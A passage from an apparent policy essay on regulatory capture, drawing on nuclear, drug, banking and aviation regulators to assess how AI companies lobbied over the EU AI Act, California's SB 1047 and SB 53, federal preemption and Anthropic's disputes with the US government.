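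According to the commission, officials decided in the early 1990s that plants need not prepare for a long loss of all power, and asked the operators to help write the justification. By 2006 both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cause such a loss. TEPCO and the industry's federation resisted stricter rules, which could have interrupted operations at existing plants and helped opponents who were suing to close them. NISA asked operators to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines, but then let the work lag for years.

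The Japanese case meets more of Carpenter and Moss's standard than either American case. NISA knew of the danger, the industry lobbied against the remedy for its own reasons, and the rules stayed weak on the point that later mattered. It is unclear how much the lobbying changed. Japan imports nearly all its fuel, and its governments had treated nuclear power as a national goal for decades, so officials might have protected the plants even if TEPCO had never contacted them. NISA's staff also changed posts every few years, like other Japanese civil servants, and had to learn from the companies they supervised. NISA's knowledge of the danger was also incomplete, because TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible but did not give the agency that result until four days before the disaster.

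The Onagawa power station was closer to the centre of the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a wave almost as high, but it shut down safely because its owner had chosen to build it nearly 15 metres above the sea. NISA regulated both plants. Its weakness allowed TEPCO to run the risk but did not force it to, and a company whose managers took tsunamis seriously kept its plant safe under the same lax rules. We should expect a weak AI regulator to do most harm in the same way, by leaving the least careful developer alone.

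### Separating promotion from safety

After the accident, Japan abolished NISA and created a new authority outside the industry ministry. The new body kept most of the country's reactors shut for years while it reviewed them, and in 2024 it refused a restart for the first time. But public opinion had turned sharply against nuclear power, so the change in behaviour may owe as much to the disaster as to the reorganisation.

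The United States tried the same remedy, though no meltdown had prompted it. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. At hearings in the early 1970s, government scientists testified about their doubts over reactors' emergency cooling, doubts the commission's managers had played down. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving research and promotion to one body and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

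The split did less at first than its supporters had hoped, because much of the staff moved to the new agency and kept their old habits. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook had survived and that the NRC had sometimps put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The NRC greatly tightened its rules and inspections only after the accident, and it could still be lenient. In 2001 it let the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a shutdown for inspection, and workers later found that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company expense. A separate agency can thus still be captured, even though it no longer has an official duty to promote the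 industry.

The more common complaint is that the NRC became too cautious. The first American reactor to go from application to operation under the NRC opened in Georgia in 2023. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million preparing to apply for approval of its first design. Until recently the NRC had no duty to consider what the country loses when a reactor is not built. If utilities burn coal instead, the air pollution kills people, and nobody will connect their deaths with a delayed licence.

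But the industry's collapse began too early for the NRC to be its main cause. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, mostly because demand for electricity slowed while interest rates and building costs rose. Stricter rules added to the costs, especially when they changed halfway through construction. Separating the two jobs leaves open how strict a safety agency should be, but it makes the decision public, because a legislature that wants more reactors has to say so. Congress did this in 2024, when it told the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

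The Minerals Management Service leased offshore drilling rights, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 workers. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 blog post, calls the agency a textbook case because its staff had accepted meals and gifts from oil companies, and says the Obama administration divided its work among three new bodies. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan, whose study appears in Moss and Carpenter's book, found that industry influence was real but that voters and legislators had also pushed the agency towards the industry by giving it aims that were hard to reconcile. An agency that has to raise billions from drilling will be reluctant to stop it, even if its staff accept no gifts.

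This matters for AI because governments often make the same agency responsible for both safety and promotion. The American office that tests frontier models, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. If the office were moved out of the department, no single official would have to answer for both the industry's growth and its safety, though the move would not protect the office from a president who wanted speed, or give it enough experts. Combining the two roles is a worse problem in a state AI laboratory, which has to supervise itself.

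### Drug approvals and the value of a reputation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has as much power over its industry as any US regulator, because no company can sell a new medicine in the country without its approval. Critics have more often accused it of keeping good drugs from patients than of serving drug companies, although Stigler's theory would lead us to expect those companies to control it.

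The FDA's most famous decision was its refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. An American company applied to sell the drug in 1960. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the agency, thought the evidence of safety was too weak and kept asking for more, although the company contacted the FDA about 50 times to hurry her. News then emerged that thalidomide had caused severe malformations in thousands of babies. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and in 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

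In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, Daniel Carpenter argues that the agency's officials have long protected its reputation. Doctors, scientists, journalists and legislators watch what the FDA does, and it needs their respect to keep its authority. Protecting that reputation is still a selfish motive, so it does not require officials to be better than other people. But it discourages capture, because an agency known for approving whatever companies send it would lose the respect its power depends on. Companies also have a reason to value a strict regulator, since FDA approval convinces doctors that a drug is worth prescribing.

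Reputation can also make an agency too strict. Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 law found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. He estimated that patients lost much more from good drugs that never arrived than they gained by avoiding useless ones. Other researchers have pointed out that the number was already falling before 1962 and also fell in other countries, so the law probably caused only part of the decline. But nobody has claimed that the FDA was rushing drugs to market in those years, as corrosive capture would have led it to do.

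That caution caused delays, which Congress tried to reduce in 1992. Drug companies began to pay fees for each application, and in return the FDA promised to decide most cases by a deadline. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched together in the last two months before the deadline. Drugs approved in those months were later withdrawn, or given severe warnings, more often than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed how the researchers had classified some of the drugs. The researchers corrected their figures but maintained that the pattern still held.

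Hard cases may take longest and so be decided near the deadline, which would explain part of the result without any rushing. But if rushing is to blame, the harm came from a deadline that Congress passed openly, with support from patients as well as companies, and no official had to do anyone a favour. The 18-month limit for reactors could have the same effect. So could a law that gave an AI office 30 days to test each new model, because its staff would have to allow the release of models they still had doubts about.

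Like OTS, the FDA collects fees from the companies it regulates, and these now pay for nearly half of its budget. But WaMu could threaten, even if only implicitly, to change its regulator, while a drug company that dislikes the FDA can only give up the American market. There are also many drug companies, and none supplies close to 15% of the agency's income. The danger in fees therefore seems to come more from a payer's ability to leave and its share of the total than from payment itself.

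None of this has made the FDA immune to industry influence. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, an expensive Alzheimer's drug, although its outside advisers had voted overwhelmingly that the evidence was inadequate. Congressional investigators later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer. Drug regulators elsewhere have done worse. Moss and Carpenter note that France replaced its agency after the scandal over Mediator, a diabetes drug that damaged patients' hearts and stayed on sale for decades.

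Moss and Carpenter also warn that an approval system can favour large companies even if the regulator has not been captured. An honest regulator may judge an established company's new product faster because it already knows the company's earlier ones. If a small AI developer waits longer than OpenAI for a decision, the delay alone would not prove favouritism.

An AI testing office would struggle to build a reputation like the FDA's. Thousands of doctors can see whether a drug harms their patients, and medical journals publish the trials. Few people outside the leading AI developers can tell whether a test for dangerous abilities was thorough, and those who can may hope to work for one of those developers. The office would have to satisfy a larger audience if it published its methods and invited outside researchers to repeat its tests.

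### Why inquiries make regulators look worse than they are

In the first of these cases, the law determined which failures the public would hear about. Thorson's office had to review a regulator's work whenever a bank's failure cost the insurance fund more than a set amount. Between September 2007 and April 2010, 65 banks under the Treasury's two regulators failed, 49 of them with losses above that amount, and he had completed 17 of the required reviews by the end of that period. WaMu did not qualify, because another bank bought it at no cost to the fund, and he examined it only because of its size. No law required anyone to study banks that corrected their problems after OTS criticised them.

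Carpenter and Moss observe that claims of capture multiplied after the financial crisis and the oil spill, often with little evidence. They compare this to suspecting a son of murder because he argued with his father a few days before the father was killed. The police would be right to question the son, but a jury could not convict him because of the argument. We might add that most fathers and sons who argue are never investigated by the police. Similarly, many regulators whose industries have had no disaster may have friendly emails like Reich's in their files.

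Suppose a country has 100 safety regulators and industry has captured 30 of them. Over ten years, a captured regulator has a 10% chance of presiding over a disaster, and an independent one has a 2% chance. We should expect three disasters under captured regulators and 1.4 under independent ones. About 68% of the inquiries would then find a captured regulator, although only 30% of regulators were captured. If investigators also tend to see capture in any regulator that has failed, the share of reports that find capture would be higher still. Inquiries can show how capture works, and that it makes disasters more likely, but someone who read only these inquiries would greatly overestimate how common it is.

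Aviation's wider safety record is much better than its worst case suggests. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculates that between 1968 and 1977 passengers worldwide had about one chance in 350,000 of dying on a flight. Between 2018 and 2022 the risk was about one in 13.7 million, even though that period includes both 737 MAX crashes. Flying thus became nearly 40 times safer while the FAA was delegating more and more of its work to manufacturers.

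Regulators deserve only part of the credit for this, because engines and navigation improved, and airlines and manufacturers lose customers when planes crash. But the improvement also depended partly on institutions that governments built, such as independent accident investigators with no power to punish and systems that let pilots report mistakes without fear of losing their jobs. The record is evidence against the view that a regulator close to its industry must be useless. By Carpenter and Moss's test, any capture of the FAA was probably weak.

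The comparison with aviation offers only limited reassurance about AI, because aviation became safe by investigating thousands of accidents, each of which killed at most a few hundred people, and correcting the cause before the next one. A regulator that learns this way can be wrong quite often and still improve safety. If the first serious failure of an advanced AI system could be a catastrophe, the regulator would have to be right before it had a record to learn from, and an inquiry afterwards might be of little use.

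A government could avoid some of the bias by holding inquiries without waiting for a disaster. An inspector general could pick a few AI test reports at random each year, read the emails behind them and publish the results. If anyone had done this at OTS in 2005, a random sample of its banks might have revealed the gap between findings and ratings three years before it mattered. It would also have shown how many banks the agency had supervised well.

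## Lobbying records and interviews on who shapes AI rules

The investigators of WaMu and Boeing obtained the companies' internal emails and minutes. Nobody has yet obtained an AI company's lobbying files in this way. Researchers have instead read companies' public submissions, compared what companies asked for with what legislators passed, and interviewed people who watch the lobbying.

### What experts told interviewers

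In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
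| Academic capture, such as funding for university research | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding data | 9 |
| Status of company executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials discuss and how they measure them. Interviewees described companies warning officials that regulation would mean losing an AI race with China, or treating diversity in the pictures a model generates as the main test of its ethics. A company that succeeds at this doesn't need to offer officials jobs or donations. They may sincerely come to share its view, as OTS seems to have come to share WaMu's.

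Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, and two of them saw little sign of it. One of the two said developers had not yet made enough money from their products for this to be a goal, an argument that has weakened as their revenues have grown. The other thought regulatory barriers mattered little when training a model already costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

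The counts have limits beyond the small sample. People who have just read a list of channels will tend to choose from it, and they can only report what they have seen. A congressional aide meets lobbyists every week but would probably never hear about a threat to a colleague. The number of interviews that named a channel is also a poor measure of how much that channel changed policy. No government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the interviewees could say almost nothing about how regulators would behave.

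Counts of lobbyists have a similar weakness. Wei and colleagues cite the campaign group Public Citizen's finding that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, but the figure doesn't show what those lobbyists wanted or whether they agreed with one another.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 tactics and found 249 instances. They stress that they did not measure how much capture occurs. One of the two most common groups of tactics was breaking or stretching existing laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and competition. A company that breaks a privacy law has captured the regulator only if its influence is why the regulator lets it go, so the count includes much more than capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

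### Safety research as a reason to wait

Companies can also set the agenda with safety research. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) apply the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between using technology to avoid a law and using it to change one. For example, a company that trains a model on artificial data may avoid privacy rules by arguing that it never collected the data from anyone. Tests for dangerous abilities can help companies change or delay the law.

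The leading developers have published policies that promise stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. They present the tests as rigorous enough to support these promises, but they have also told legislators that the science of testing is too young for detailed rules. Anthropic called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" in its 2024 response to a California bill. Further research, some of it paid for by companies, then makes the voluntary policies look more credible while legislation is delayed.

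Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or show that a legislator changed a rule because of this argument. The people making it may also believe it, since a law that prescribed the tests of 2023 would soon have been out of date. One way to check is to see whether a company accepts binding tests once the science has improved. Anthropic asked for them in 2026, which we would not expect if the argument had only been an excuse for delay, though the details of its request are less reassuring.

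### What companies tell regulators in writing

Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten US federal agencies. They cut 13,698 comments to 2,664, mainly by removing those shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared kinds of commenter, allowing for the comment's length, the organisation that wrote it and the proposal it answered.

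Businesses supplied less evidence than most other organisations. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a comment of the same length cited nearly ten if it came from a university and about nine if it came from a civil society group. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, a share no higher than in other groups. Of 779 commenters, 38 made more than half of all self-citations, and these included 13 civil society groups and ten businesses.

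Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. This seems right within the study's limits. They did not examine what the websites contained, and a company's report on its own model, which may be the most influential document an official reads, could count as a website. An unsourced claim can also sway an official who cannot check it. The 709 business comments came from companies of every kind, so the averages may not describe the few that build frontier models. Those companies can also make their best arguments in private meetings. The study could not measure whether agencies followed anyone's advice, partly because many of the proposals have not led to rules.

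### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

We can only tell whether lobbying changed anything by looking at particular laws, such as the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 after three years of negotiation. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that 77% of the AI meetings that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry. Others described attempts to raise the computing power threshold for stricter rules, and to move duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the companies that use them. The second change would have eased the burden on the largest developers and added to that of thousands of smaller firms.

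Yew and Judge recount that Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law mostly exempts open-source systems. But small developers and academic researchers had also asked for an exemption, and the exemption does not apply to high-risk uses.

A bigger campaign failed to remove binding rules for general-purpose models from the EU's AI Act. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing those rules with codes of conduct. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had become a shareholder in and adviser to the French developer Mistral, lobbied for looser rules. Two people interviewed by Wei and colleagues independently cited his case as an example of the revolving door. But the French government also wanted a national rival to the American companies, so it might have sided with Mistral anyway. The final Act kept binding duties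 for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful.

The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with input from companies and civil society groups. According to Birhane and colleagues, each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights were optional. Even so, when the code appeared in July 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign.

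Industry did better in 2026, when the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties will now begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026 for uses such as screening job applicants, and in August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

The delay is a plausible case of corrosive capture. The other explanation is that European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards companies needed to comply. But companies help write those standards, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing the work. If so, industry influence was partly responsible for the missing standards too. Frontier model developers gained less from the delay than makers of hiring software did, because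 the duties for general-purpose models were already in force and the EU did not postpone them.

### California's two bills

California's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused such harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law covering only the largest models might give the public a false sense of security.

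In a long reply to a critic in December 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described his own part in the lobbying over the bill. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) printed the reply in full in Chinese. He had thought the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and Anthropic was still too small to count. He spent weeks on the text, wrote most of a letter proposing amendments, and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, but they decided even the amended bill was too strict. Anthropic then sent a letter of cautious support, and Amodei called the governor. He also says an investor had threatened the company to make it oppose the bill outright.

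A year later Newsom signed SB 53, California's disclosure law, which puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei says Anthropic had worked on a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for the bill. The bill's author then had to compromise until at least one other large developer was neutral on it.

If this is true, one or more large companies obtained a weaker law in return for dropping their opposition. Participants rarely describe how industry pressure changed a text. Amodei is not a neutral witness, since safety advocates have criticised Anthropic for supporting a weak law and his account blames others. There were also other reasons for a lighter law. An expert panel that Newsom appointed after the veto recommended transparency, and SB 1047's opponents had included academics and members of Congress. Even so, the case comes close to Carpenter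 and Moss's standard. It would be weak capture, because SB 53 gives Californians more protection than they had with no law.

### The campaign to override state laws

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to override them. In 2025 a budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI regulation. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, four of the richest companies in the world, lobbied for the ban, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that industries simply buy the policies they want.

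President Trump took another approach in December 2025, when he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, though Birhane and colleagues describe this one as banning state regulation.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a more serious attempt in June 2026, when they published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models and, in exchange, impose new federal duties on developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with laws in California, New York and Illinois.

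The federal draft covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, as the state laws do. It would exempt developers with revenue of $50 million or less, which is more generous to small companies than the state laws are. The largest developers would need an audit by a licensed outside body every six months, and the government could order extra audits after an incident. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The state laws don't clearly cap the total for a single day, so a developer that broke several rules at once might pay less under the federal draft.

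If Congress passed the draft, it would be hard to call the result capture by the largest developers, since they would escape state rules but bear almost all the cost of the federal ones. The danger is that Congress might later weaken the federal rules or fail to fund them while still overriding state rules.

### Money in elections

Companies have also tried to change who sits in Congress and the state legislatures. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes state AI laws and supports candidates who want light regulation. Meta put $65 million into its own political groups. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

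In Tullock's model of a rent-seeking contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending. On these figures, the opponents of regulation had $190 million of the $210 million, which gives them about a 90% chance. Yet Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged after the November 2026 elections that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. The figures leave out later donations, and Transformer did not think AI had decided many races. But money seems to have had less effect than the model predicts, perhaps because voters already had opinions about AI.

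Olson's argument about privileged groups explains why each AI company can afford a campaign, but the companies also paid for campaigns against each other, so they are not acting as one industry.

### Developers who asked for rules

By mid-2026 some leading developers were asking for stricter federal rules. In June Amodei proposed a regulator modelled on the one for aviation, covering only developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue. Beyond transparency, it would require tests and audits that could block a model's release. Amodei says no other large developer had supported this before. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made his own proposal in July.

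Amodei then argued in an essay for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the most dangerous kinds of progress so that safety work can keep up. He also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. The Associated Press reported that in September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

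The subscribers' suspicion has good theoretical support. Price-fixing was one of Stigler's four favours, and an agreement to release better models more slowly could have a similar effect. Each company would spend less on the race, and customers would wait longer for improvements. A slowdown across all companies would also keep the leading company ahead. But if racing creates a serious danger that no company can reduce by stopping alone, an agreement may be the only remedy, and to outsiders it would look the same as one made for profit. A court can decide whether the companies made an agreement, but would find it much harder to decide whether the public would be better off with one.

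On 30 November Amodei published a second essay on the subject. In it he calls for internal risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, and outside evaluators who work inside companies with much the same access as employees. He also proposes waiting periods when AI is speeding up the development of its successors, and limits on the pace of releases when safety problems remain. Federal law would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei warned against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

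### The bill Anthropic wrote

One reason for the cool response was a bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown privately to members of Congress. Politico published it in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control.

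Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this power would be hard to use. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would give no special weight to the opinion of the department or of the evaluators who had tested it. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the bill doesn't require it to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. The evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them. The bill would also override state laws on frontier models without letting the department set new standards, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

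If evaluators think there is a 5% chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people within three years, the expected toll is 500 deaths, ten times the bill's threshold. A judge could still find that this risk is not imminent, and the model would stay on sale.

Hashim accepts that the bill has good parts, including rules on companies' security and on models that escape control. But he considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the version of the Obernolte and Trahan proposal introduced in July. After the leak, Anthropic said the language on overriding state laws was not precise enough and promised to revise it.

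Amodei concedes more in his reply, as 凤凰网 reports it. He says Anthropic should not have made the text look like a complete bill, that the override was too broad, and that he had not read the text himself. He describes it as a quick attempt to put the June proposal into legal language for congressional offices that had asked for it, and says he meant other parts to follow.

But he defends the role of the court. He thinks agencies become stricter when they must justify themselves to a judge, because agencies that can block products as they please never have to develop a rigorous process and may end up more lenient. The FDA is a counterexample, since it is known for its strictness even though it can refuse a drug without first going to court. The burden of proof probably matters more than the court. A drug company has to show that its product is safe, but under Anthropic's bill the government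 would have to show that a model was dangerous.

### The accusation and the answer

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to capture regulation, and blamed it for a wave of state laws that hurt startups. There is a good case for his view. Anthropic already employs testers and publishes safety policies, so laws requiring these things would cost it little. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, a former congressional aide, suggested that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them. Exemptions based on revenue protect a startup only until it is big enough to compete. Anthropic has also campaigned for limits on chip exports to China, which hold back foreign rivals, including some that give their models away. And if a regulator gains the power to block releases, the companies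 with the most lobbyists and technical staff will be best placed to influence it.

Anthropic also has a strong answer to the charge of capture. Startups are among its most important customers, and the laws it has supported exempt them from the heaviest duties. It has asked for the government to have the power to block model releases, including its own, and Amodei thinks its lobbying is partly why some government departments have been hostile to it. He says he read public choice theory while working on SB 1047 to find out whether the charge was fair. He concluded that capture is real in some industries, but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation makes almost no sense. He admits that Anthropic has biases, but argues its experience training and releasing models helps it see how a rule would work in practice.

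Nobody outside the company can check Amodei's motives, and he could easily have both a sincere belief in safety and a commercial interest. In Yandle's terms, a company can be both Baptist and bootlegger. We can learn more from who would pay for each measure, who is exempt, and what each company lobbied for.

| Measure | Who bears the cost | Who is exempt | What developers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
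| SB 1047 | Developers of the costliest models | Developers of cheaper models | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers below the computing threshold | Anthropic supported it, and others accepted it after it was weakened | Law |
| Ten-year ban on state AI rules | People whom state rules would protect | Nearly all AI companies would escape state rules | Google, Meta and others supported it, and Anthropic opposed it | Rejected 99–1 |
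| EU delay for high-risk systems | People whom the duties would protect | Companies that make or use these systems, for 12 to 16 months | Mistral and many other European companies asked for a delay | Adopted |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier developers, and the public if a dangerous model stays on sale | Developers of less advanced models | Anthropic wrote it | Leaked and under revision |

### Protective or corrosive

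The case for protective capture is weak so far. If the leading developers expected safety laws to shut out newcomers, most of them should have supported SB 1047, but they fought it. A defender of Stigler's theory could reply that they fought it because it exempted smaller companies, which would fit the earlier licence example. But then we would expect them to have campaigned for a version without the exemption, and they mainly asked for lighter duties or federal rules instead.

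The costs are also too small to keep many rivals out. If outside audits cost $10 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay 2% of it, while one with $10 billion would pay 0.1%. That would put the smaller company at a disadvantage, but training one model may cost $1 billion, and the audits would add only 1% to that.

Waiting periods could be a greater obstacle. A newcomer with enough money to last a year would spend a quarter of it during a three-month wait, while an established company could keep selling its existing models. If Congress takes up Amodei's latest proposals, whether the waiting periods apply to newcomers will matter more than who pays for audits.

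The evidence of corrosive influence is better. Large companies opposed SB 1047 until it failed and accepted SB 53 once it was weaker, and European companies won most of the delay they asked for. Industry was one cause among several in both California and Europe. But it lost the vote on the ten-year ban and failed to remove binding rules for general-purpose models from the AI Act. This record fits Peltzman's model better than full capture, which would not have produced it. In Peltzman's model, politicians give an industry part of what it wants, and less when voters are paying attention.

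Anthropic's draft bill has elements of both. It would have imposed tests on Anthropic and its main rivals but made the results hard to act on. Hashim attributes this to the company's recent experience of a "capricious executive branch". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thinks Anthropic worries more about what the government might do to it than about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. If they are right, the bill's weakest provisions came from distrust of the state. Requiring court approval would protect a company from a president who wanted to punish it, but would also obstruct an honest official who had found a dangerous model.

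## How the US government has treated frontier AI companies and its own testing office

Anthropic had two serious disputes with the US government in the first half of 2026, which may explain why the company's draft bill would have required officials to persuade a court before blocking a model. The government was Anthropic's customer in the first dispute and acted as a regulator in the second, although Congress had passed no law for regulating frontier models.

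Four explanations could account for how officials acted in these disputes and treated their own testing office. A company may have steered them for its own benefit, an agency may have wanted more money or power, political leaders may have wanted to punish a critic or keep control for themselves, or officials may have been sincerely worried about security. Several of these explanations can apply to the same decision, so the most useful facts are those we would expect under one explanation but not the others.

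### The Pentagon and the supply chain label

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred the military from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), whose account follows a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

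Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* reports that the Pentagon argued the limits were unnecessary because the law and military policy already covered them. OpenAI and xAI accepted its terms. An elected government also has good reason to object if a supplier decides which lawful operations its armed forces may carry out. But if the law and policy already ruled out the two uses, the Pentagon would have given up little by promising to avoid them. Anthropic had some reason to want the promise in a contract, because the department can change its own policies without asking anyone.

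The government went further than switching the Pentagon to another supplier. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label no American business had received before. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

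Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended one of the designations and the wider government ban. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her remark that a department worried about its chain of command "could just stop using Claude". Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called her decision a disgrace and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

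Lin struck down the designation on 27 August as illegal retaliation against a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she observed the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after applying the label, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reports that she concluded officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance". Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

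A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the judges disagreed about how seriously to take the department's fear.

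That fear could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems. It is a much weaker explanation for the ban on civilian agencies using it, since a civil servant who drafts letters with Claude does not endanger a military operation. Trump had also publicly attacked the company. The wider ban is therefore the best evidence in this dispute that leaders used their power to punish a critic.

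The other two explanations have less support. OpenAI and xAI stood to win the work that Anthropic lost, but nobody has produced evidence that either asked for the label. The Pentagon gained no money from the dispute and lost a supplier it still wanted. It did gain bargaining power, because the next company that wants limits in a defence contract will know what may happen if it refuses the Pentagon's terms.

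### Three days from launch to order

The second dispute concerned Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find unknown weaknesses in software and work out how to attack them. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. From April it gave access to a dozen American companies that wanted to repair their own systems, then to about 40 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic then added about 50. One of those added was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it quickly withdrew the company's access when officials asked, but the episode damaged trust. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls.

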